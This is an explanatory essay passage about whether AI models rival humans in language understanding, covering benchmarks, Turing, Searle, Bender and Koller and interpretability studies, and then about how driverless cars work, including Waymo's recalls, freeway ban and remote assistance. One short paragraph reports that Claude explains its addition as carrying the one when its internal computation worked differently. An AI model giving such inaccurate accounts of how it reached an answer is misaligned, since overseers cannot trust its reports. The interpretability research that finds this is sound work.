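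Ambiguity still causes failures in 2026 models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed to infer that the two nurses with a men's world record are men, an inference much like the one about the trophy. A model can therefore do extremely well on Winograd schemas and still miss such a clue when its main task is something else.

SimpleBench, a benchmark from 2024, has trick questions that need no special knowledge. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question is how many whole cubes are left at the end. Models tended to do the arithmetic, while people realised that the ice would melt. Nine people averaged 84%, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 42%. A year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. At that pace, the models of late 2026 have probably caught up with at least this small group of people.

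### Grammar and smaller languages

Results vary more in languages other than English. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, gave models puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A solver might get some phrases in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, with their translations, and have to translate a new phrase such as "the male impalas' horns". Solvers work out the grammar from the examples, so they don't need to know Hadza beforehand.

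The researchers gave models the same 90 problems in 15 languages, including English and Estonian. A model that reasons equally well in every language should score about the same in each. Results for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 varied substantially by language across these problems and the other tasks, which included writing and summarising. The study is a year old and has no score for ordinary speakers of each language, so it can't establish whether the models fall short of them.

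RWS's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) announced a more recent test, a benchmark called M-GATE, in August. RWS sells translation and AI data services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need checking. For each of 30 languages, linguists wrote 100 tricky sentences, half of them with a deliberate error, and 70 models had to say which sentences were correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. In Fijian, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored below 50% and Meta's Muse Spark only 23%.

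Random guessing on 100 such sentences gives a score between 40% and 60% more than 95% of the time, so Muse Spark, which scored 23%, must have made systematic errors. One explanation is that the linguists looked for correct sentences that sound wrong, and presumably also for errors that are easy to miss. A model that judges sentences by how natural they sound could then score worse than chance. The linguists' English example is "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would," which is correct, though many English speakers might reject it. RWS gives no human scores, so the test can show that models differ but not that they are worse than Fijian speakers.

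RWS reported more encouraging results in *AI's Language Gap Is Closing*, where Google's Gemini Pro scored more than 4.5 out of 5 for text in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda that earlier models had struggled to write coherently. But the study also found that a new version of GPT had fallen behind smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor had been competitive, so users of smaller languages can't assume that each new release will be better in their language.

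### The same question in other words

An average score doesn't show whether a system answers consistently. Suppose someone words each test question in five ways, and a model gets 95% of the answers right. If its mistakes always fall on the same questions, it will get all five versions right for 95% of the questions. If they fall at random, it will do so for only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, of them. The average score is the same in both cases, but the model is much harder to rely on in the second, because a user can't tell which wording will fail.

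Vittoria Dentella and colleagues measured a simpler kind of consistency in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024). They gave 400 people and seven models the same 40 short comprehension questions, and asked each question more than once. For example, if John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy? People were right 89% of the time and GPT-4, the best model, 83%, but most of the other models were far behind. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 87% of the time, while the models ranged from 66% to 83%.

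Those models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably get nearly all of these questions right, and so be consistent on this test too. The remaining inconsistency is likely to be in harder material, such as long documents, less common languages and sentences with a clue that is easy to miss. People also contradict themselves when a question is reworded, so a fair comparison would give people and models several versions of each item and count the item only if every answer was right. There is strong evidence that current models match ordinary readers' average scores on short English texts, but much weaker evidence that they are as consistent across rewordings.

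## Does passing tests show that a machine understands language?

The answer depends on what "understanding" means. If it means responding to language as well as a person does, good enough tests can show it, and current models pass many of them. If it also requires conscious experience, or a connection between words and the things they refer to, test scores may not be enough. Researchers have also looked inside models and found both representations of meaning and crude shortcuts.

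### Turing's substitute question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought it absurd to answer the original question from the way people ordinarily use the words, because that would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

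Alan Turing accepted that his imitation game could be unfair to machines. A machine might think so differently from people that it played badly, just as slow arithmetic would give away a person pretending to be a computer. Failing the game therefore wouldn't prove that a machine can't think.

The harder objection was that a machine might pass without thinking. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard would rule out other people too, since nobody can feel someone else's feelings, and that in practice we politely assume everyone thinks. He added that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day"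 would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine agrees that it would scan but says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. But other people have brains like one's own, and the same behaviour is weaker evidence of experience in something built very differently, such as a computer. The Turing tests that LLMs have passed were also much less searching than Turing's oral examination, because the judges mostly made small talk.

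### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't.

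Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain ones back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, or that he is handing back answers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

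1. The man in the room carries out the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. The computer has nothing, as far as understanding goes, that he lacks.
5. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle's conclusion applies only to programs. He thought that machines can obviously think, since people are machines of a sort. In his view, the brain produces understanding through its physical causal powers, whereas a program only manipulates symbols, which have "only a syntax but no semantics". He assumed for the sake of the argument that a computer could answer as well as a person.

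Supporters of the systems reply say that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Someone might insist that he now contains a separate subsystem that understands Chinese. Searle replied that this subsystem would know only which squiggle follows which, whereas the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He also thought the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things, since one can describe a stomach as processing information.

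Searle's answer isn't conclusive. The man can report only what his English-speaking self understands, and critics who believe in the subsystem don't expect that self to know Chinese. But Searle was right that his critics can't just point to the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

Intuition is also a poor guide to what a system this large, taken as a whole, would or wouldn't understand. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test, has 405 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need about 26,000 years to produce one fragment.

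The robot reply is that the room lacks a connection with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, and its symbols would then mean something. Searle pointed out that this abandons strong AI, because it concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know either of these things and understands no more than before.

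The first answer seems right, but the second is weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, which hold, roughly, that a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between them. On such a theory, the word refers to the thing whether or not the man inside the room knows about the connection.

Other critics proposed a program that simulates the firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could reproduce the pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle argued that the simulation would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He left it to science to find out what else might have that power. Until someone can identify the power, nobody can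 check whether a particular machine has it.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument that is easier to test, because they expected the machine's answers to go wrong. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

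M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. M contains pairs (e, i), such as the words "Open the window!" paired with the request to open a particular window. Understanding e means recovering i. A model trained only to predict text gets no intents, no matter how many expressions it gets, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between them.

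To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. An octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

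Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give sensible advice. That counts against the prediction, but it isn't a clean test, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while LLMs train on an enormous amount of text, including plenty about bears. Developers also train current models on more than raw text.

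Bender and Koller answer that more text wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges. This resembles Bar-Hillel's argument that a machine would need infinitely many facts, and it fails for the same reason. A network can compute a reply to a sentence it has never encountered. But that doesn't mean the network has learned what "coconut" refers to.

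A better reply is that text is more than arbitrary form, because its patterns carry traces of the shared world people wrote it about. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the internal activity of Llama 2, which Meta trained on text. It describes these results as holding up across different prompts.

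There is also evidence from networks that each learned a single language from separate texts. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) averaged each sentence's vectors, giving a point in space, and compared how the points for translated sentences were arranged in different networks. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they mismatched the sentences.

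They then found a single rotation that lined up the English model's points with the German model's. They took the English model's internal state midway through a factual question about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into the German model. In most cases, the German model's prediction changed to the English model's answer. One plausible explanation for such similar structures in separately trained models is that their training texts describe the same world. Another is shared grammar, since the similarity was greatest between languages with similar syntax. Two models can also have similar internal structures without either structure being connected to the real world.

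Bender and Koller acknowledged that a translation system would seem to contradict them if it was trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translations, and still matched systems trained on translations. They noted that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close but doesn't meet the condition, because they used translated sentences to find the rotation.

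Many leading models now also train on images and sound. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning from such data, as far as the data reflects what speakers intend, so their conclusion about text alone doesn't apply directly to these models. But they doubt that passive exposure is enough for children, and mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German. Training on images and sound doesn't affect Searle's argument, because a picture reaches a computer as numbers, just as the robot's camera signals reached the man as symbols.

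### A board that nobody had shown the network

Researchers can partly test arguments about what prediction can teach a network by looking inside one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, like a sentence in a language of 60 words, without the rules or any mention of a board.

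After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any of the games that open on one particular square (about a quarter of all possible games), had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out what was on each square from the main network's activations, which are the numbers its units pass on while it runs. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes of this kind got about 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network.

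A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one, and then let the network continue. If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

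| Positions | Average errors without altering the activations | Average errors after altering them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that can arise in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that cannot | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network was therefore using something that works like a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network's encoding of the board is simpler than it first appeared. For each square, the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Simple vector arithmetic is enough to change this representation.

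The Othello experiment is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn more than surface correlations. It is weaker evidence about language. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas text describes the world incompletely and is often wrong. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the network's symbols refer to anything in the world, because nothing connects its internal board to discs on a real one.

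### Shared concepts and shallow rules

Similar experiments on LLMs suggest that they represent some concepts separately from the words of any one language. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features, or patterns of activity, for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. In another, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

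In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to translation. They had EuroLLM, a small multilingual model, translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. Partway through, they replaced the model's internal state with an average of its states while translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model produced the French word for "mill". The replacement came from four other languages, so it must have carried the concept in a form the model could also use for French. The researchers tested 26 versions of the model saved during training and found that such shared concepts appear early. How well a language connects to them depends on its share of the training text.

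The same study also found that, when translating from French to English, EuroLLM copied *coin* and *course* unchanged because both are also English words. The expected translations were "corner" and "racing". The researchers warn that some apparent improvements from inserting a concept came from stopping this copying, or from choosing a different sense of a word, rather than from better translation ability.

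Models have long used shortcuts like this, such as the giveaway words in GLUE. Bender and Koller describe another case. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added negated versions of the items.

Claude's arithmetic is harder to classify. To add 36 and 59, it uses one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combines them. Asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This is a problem for Turing's oral examination, because a sensible explanation may not describe what the model actually did. (People aren't always reliable about this either.)

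Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such findings to argue that there are several kinds of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect. A model has conceptual understanding if it links different descriptions of the same thing. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. A model understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule behind many facts instead of memorising each one.

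Beckmann and Queloz add that these mechanisms coexist with memorised text and shallow rules in the same model, which seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. A model may understand one sentence, in their sense, and get the next one right through memorised text or a shallow rule, so the question of whether it understands language may have no single answer. The evidence is also patchy, since Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and EuroLLM is far smaller than the leading models.

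### What the forecast requires

If "rival" means doing the task as well as people do, performance can settle the forecast about language understanding. Researchers can give people and machines the same unfamiliar texts and compare their answers. Searle's argument doesn't count against the forecast in this sense, because his imaginary machine already answers perfectly. Bender and Koller's argument is more relevant because they predict failures, but machines have gone much further with language than their argument would suggest. A fair test has to include unusual sentences, because a system that depends on shallow rules can do well on familiar material and then fail on an unusual sentence.

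Whether machines understand language in a stronger sense is likely to stay in dispute, and people could still disagree about it in 2056 even if machines by then do better than people on every language task anyone can devise. If understanding requires experience, there is no agreed test for that in a machine. If it requires words to refer to things in the world, the answer depends partly on which theory of reference is correct, and a model that controls a robot has a better claim than one trained only on text. If it requires intention, the answer depends on whether a model trained to be helpful intends to communicate anything.

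## How does a driverless car work, and where does it still need people?

In late 2026, Waymo carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. People still map the streets beforehand, advise the cars remotely and decide where and in what weather the cars run. Since November, Waymo has kept its passenger service off freeways because its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones.

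### One left turn

Suppose a driverless car in the United States is waiting at a green light to make an unprotected left turn, which means it has no green arrow and oncoming traffic doesn't have to stop. Another car is 70 metres away and approaching at 14 metres per second (about 31 miles per hour), so it will arrive in five seconds. A pedestrian is standing near the kerb of the street the driverless car is about to enter. The numbers are invented, but the steps the car follows are standard.

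The car's cameras record colour and detail, such as the traffic light and the direction the pedestrian is facing. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a pulse comes back after a time t, the object is at a distance

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A pulse reflected by the oncoming car returns after 0.47 millionths of a second, which gives about 70 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in their frequency also gives the oncoming car's speed. Neural networks turn all these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed.

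The software must also work out where the car is. Satellite navigation can be several metres out, and a lane is only about three and a half metres wide, so the software compares nearby kerbs, poles and lane markings with a detailed stored map and adjusts its estimate of the car's position until they line up. The map also shows where pedestrian crossings are and which traffic light applies to each lane.

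Another network predicts what other road users will do in the next few seconds, giving a probability for each of several possibilities. It might predict that the oncoming car will almost certainly go straight on, and that the pedestrian has an 85% chance of staying put and a 15% chance of stepping onto the crossing.

The planning software then considers several possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest expected cost:

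expected cost = Σ (probability of an outcome × cost of that outcome)

The turn takes four seconds, so the car could just get across in time. But if the pedestrian steps out, it will have to stop halfway, in the path of the oncoming car. Suppose engineers give that outcome a penalty of 1,000 and each second of delay a penalty of 1. Turning now has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 1,000 = 150, while waiting six seconds for the other car to pass has a penalty of 6, so the car waits. If the pedestrian were walking away and had only a 0.1% chance of stepping out, the expected penalty for turning would be 1 and the car would go.

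Finally, the control software converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects the car whenever it strays. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the car can still brake if the pedestrian does something unlikely.

### One network or several, cameras or lidar

A modular design like this makes faults easier to trace. Waymo reported the construction-zone incidents of spring 2026 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones (a sensing fault), given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning fault), or both. Engineers can work on each fault separately.

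The weakness of a modular design is that each stage passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the list of objects gives a pedestrian's position and speed but leaves out a wave of the hand, the planner can't respond to the wave. An end-to-end system, such as Tesla's, avoids this by using a single network to turn camera images into steering and speed. Developers train it on recordings of human driving until its output resembles what the drivers did. The network can use any detail in the picture, but it is much harder to find out why it made a particular turn. The two designs are less different than they sound, because Waymo also relies on large networks, though it keeps intermediate results that engineers can check.

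Tesla also relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar in areas it has mapped in advance, as Dnistran explains in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that cameras should be enough because people drive using their eyes. This is reasonable in principle, but software has to infer distance from camera images, which glare or darkness can spoil, whereas lidar works in the dark and radar works in fog. If cameras missed one pedestrian in 10,000, lidar missed one in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in ten million. The real benefit is smaller because conditions such as heavy snow can affect both.

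Lidar and radar make a car more expensive, but their price is falling. In *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), the analyst Sam Abuelsamid says that Waymo's latest equipment costs about half as much as the previous generation. He estimates that Waymo pays $60,000 to $70,000 for a fully equipped Ojai, its newest vehicle, compared with $140,000 to $150,000 for its older Jaguars. Tesla still has a price advantage, since it sells its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990. But extra sensors don't solve every problem. The Waymos that drove between traffic cones into closed lanes had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

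### Automation levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies vehicles by how much of the driving is left to a person.

| Level | What the system does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watch the road constantly |
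| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives within its operating domain and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within that domain |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and no vehicle is at Level 5. T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* calls the Cybercab a Level 5 vehicle because it has no steering wheel, but also says it may operate only in set areas, which makes it Level 4. The levels don't measure skill, so a Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car with an attentive person at the wheel.

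An operating domain can shrink as well as grow. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). These changes made the cars less likely to encounter a flood, but no better at dealing with one.

### Rare events

A few good rides are very weak evidence of safety. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026) describes almost flawless trips in San Francisco with Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, but explains that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. If a system made a serious mistake once every 50,000 miles, someone who took a hundred rides of 4.25 miles, the average length of a Waymo passenger trip in California, would have less than a 1% chance of experiencing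 one.

This also explains why a driver-assistance system can seem almost ready to drive alone when it isn't. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the idea of gradually developing such a system into a driverless one a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in criticizing this strategy, which is Tesla's, but the statistical point is sound. The last few mistakes are hard to find, and a supervising driver prevents many of them from causing a crash.

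A typical American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so they would meet a situation that arises once in a million miles about once in 74 years. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, so they would have met such a situation about 33 times. The training data may contain few examples of it, and engineers can simulate only the situations they think of.

People often use general knowledge to handle unfamiliar situations, much as they do when they read that a box is in a pen. According to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, an official told the city council that a Waymo drove into a farmers market after someone moved a road-closure sign and the car treated it as the edge of the road. Most people would have realised from the stalls and shoppers that the street was closed.

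Copying one trained driver into every car also copies its faults. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. When one human driver makes a mistake, six others don't usually make it the same day. But Waymo could update the software of every affected car within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Help from a distance

When the software can't resolve a situation, the car can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed. Waymo's assistants give advice but don't steer, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. According to TechYes (2026), Tesla has acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive its cars.

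Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most crashes. The video delay and the assistant's reaction could easily take a second, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 13 metres in that time. An assistant can help a car get past a badly parked truck, but if a child runs out from behind the truck, the car has to brake by itself.

Bad advice can also be dangerous. Seven companies told Senator Markey's office (2026) that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this. The office also found that the delay between car and assistant varied among companies, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is safe.

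California publishes figures on how often Waymo's cars need help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance from July to September 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles and four per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter. Cars may request help more often than this, because the figure counts only stops and an assistant might also advise a moving car.

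Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet was driving about four million miles a week. If California's rate of stops applied everywhere, each assistant would have handled a stop about every 36 minutes. Remote help therefore looks cheap compared with paying a driver for each car.

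The average is a poor guide to days when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo had to take its cars off the road, which eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes to traffic lights that weren't working. A human driver can decide what to do at a dark traffic light without asking anyone. Waymo said after the power cut that its cars could treat one as a four-way stop but sometimes asked an assistant to confirm, and that the power cut had caused a surge in these requests.

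### Where Waymo drives

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company has reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Most of the fleet is in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver.

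In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But over the whole quarter, 47.9% of its miles there were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas. Taxis with human drivers also cover many miles empty, so the empty miles are more of a problem for Waymo's profits than evidence of poor driving.

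Waymo opened freeways to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop twice. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. After seven incidents in the Bay Area in May, the company halted its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passengers in Phoenix could take freeway rides again from 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

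The new software didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered another active construction zone in the Bay Area. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo has continued testing on freeways with people at the wheel. In early December, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* still listed the withdrawal as a safety concern and gave no date for a return.

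Freeways are fairly simple to drive because they have no pedestrians, traffic lights or left turns across oncoming traffic. Construction makes them much harder because, as Fox News (2026) points out, the map no longer matches the road. The car then has to work out from cones and signs which lanes are open while driving at high speed near workers on foot.

### Snow, floods, school buses and police

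Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog and freezing temperatures, but that it was still developing their ability to drive in snow. Its newest equipment is meant to work in winter conditions. Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026 and began testing in Detroit without anyone at the wheel the following month. This is Denver's first winter with the public service, so it is too early to say how well the cars will cope with heavy snow, or how often Waymo will stop running them.

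Flooding can stop a driverless car service, so it is too broad to say that the cars can handle rain. Floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio in the spring, and the company suspended rides there for about five months. It resumed them in September and opened the service to everyone in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

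American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped buses, but most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed. Stopped school buses aren't rare in a city, so this failure is more worrying than a mistake in an unusual flood.

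Waymo has had trouble with emergency scenes too. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that one car drove through the middle of a police standoff. In another incident, a car obeyed an officer directing traffic until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A person would assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November, but it is too soon to know how well the update works.

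### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. It began removing these employees in January 2026, although most of its cars still had one when it answered Senator Markey's questions. By August, the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

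Tesla has since expanded to other cities in Texas and Florida, and the number of its autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers, and Tesla didn't say at the San Antonio launch whether the cars there would have supervisors. In California, every Tesla in the service has a human driver. The state treats it as an ordinary chauffeured car service, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

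Tesla announced in September that its cars had driven a million miles without a supervisor on board (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo covers that distance in California in about three days. Tesla may catch up quickly if its cheaper cars work well, but its record is too short to show how they handle rare events.

Zoox's vehicles have no human driver. When Understanding Robots tried the service in San Francisco, people without an invitation could get only free rides from a storefront to about a dozen chosen destinations. That is a much easier test than taking passengers wherever they want in the city.

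### China and trucks

Chinese companies also run large services with nobody at the wheel. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service reached more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at its peak in October 2025. By then, two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were running cars without a supervisor on board in parts of Beijing and Guangzhou. Whether a car has a supervisor depends on the local permit, and companies usually start with one when they enter a new city. Driverless taxis can therefore work beyond easy American streets, though the Chinese services also keep to approved areas.

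Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software still drove. Kodiak has run trucks with no one on board in the oilfields of West Texas, mostly on private roads. Robotaxis and self-driving trucks typically depend on remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Construction zones could be a bigger obstacle for trucks than for taxis, because trucks do most of their driving on freeways, while taxis can often take another route.

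### From these cities to everywhere

Waymo's product manager, David Margines, told NPR that the driverless future is here but "just not everywhere yet" (Domonoske, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). In the 12 metropolitan areas for which Herger lists an estimated size, Waymo covers about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.05% of the land in the lower 48 states. Many people live in those areas, so the share of trips that a Waymo could make is much larger.

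Adding a city takes time but seems to have become fairly routine. Waymo maps the streets, tests with people at the wheel, then tests without them, and carries its own employees before it opens to the public. In Detroit, tests without a driver began about eleven months after the first cars arrived, and Abuelsamid expects the service to open to everyone in early 2027. Waymo can prepare many cities at the same time, so the number of cities alone probably won't keep driverless cars out of most of urban America for thirty years.

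Waymo's failures with construction zones, floods, school buses and police happened in places where it was already operating, so mapping more cities won't fix them. In remote areas, a car may also have no data connection, and without one it can't get remote assistance. A person with an ordinary licence can rent a car in an unfamiliar town, take the freeway through roadworks in the rain and finish the trip on an unmapped mountain road with no phone signal. No company has shown that its driverless cars can make such a trip.

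## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

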